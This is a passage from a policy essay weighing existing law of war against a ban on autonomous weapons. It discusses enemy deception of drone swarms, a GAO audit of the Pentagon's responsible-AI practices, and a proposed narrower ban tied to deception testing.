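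A ban would also help when the question of responsibility has no good answer. The Lieber Institute essay describes a hypothetical enemy who slips his own drones into a swarm with no central controller and sends false messages to the others. Neither side could predict what the swarm would do next. If it then attacked a village, foreseeability would be of little use as a test of responsibility, as the essay more or less concedes. Under a ban, the army would be at fault for deploying the swarm, and nobody would need to establish what the enemy was thinking.

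Supporters of existing law can reply that it already forbids much of this. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military target, and it requires its members to review new weapons before adopting them. These rules apply now, whereas a treaty will take years, and the countries most likely to misuse autonomous weapons may refuse to join. A broad ban might also remove weapons that spare civilians. NSPM-11 claims that AI can enable precise operations that reduce civilian harm, and an easily deceived drone may still kill fewer bystanders than artillery fired at the same trucks.

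The word "unpredictable" is also difficult to apply, because the munition might be highly predictable in ordinary traffic but entirely unpredictable when an enemy loads the vans. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover nearly every weapon with a trained classifier if it included any that some deception could redirect. If the ban ignored deception, an army could satisfy it with trials in which nobody tried to fool the weapon.

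But existing law depends heavily on armies checking themselves, and recent evidence on how well the Pentagon does this is not reassuring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that manages training on those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February.

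The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance with less force than the directive on autonomous weapons. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. Still, an army would rely on monitoring to learn that an enemy had begun to deceive its weapons. Reviews are also getting faster in a neighbouring field. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should now take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.

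Existing law seems adequate for the clear cases, such as the hospital that an enemy chose on purpose, but too weak for weapons whose behaviour under deception nobody has tested. A narrower ban could address those weapons by forbidding armies to use an autonomous weapon near civilians unless tests have shown how it behaves under the deceptions the enemy is known to use. This would give reviewers a definite rule to enforce and avoid the problem of defining unpredictability in general. Other countries would still have to take the test results largely on trust, because armies have good reason to keep them secret.
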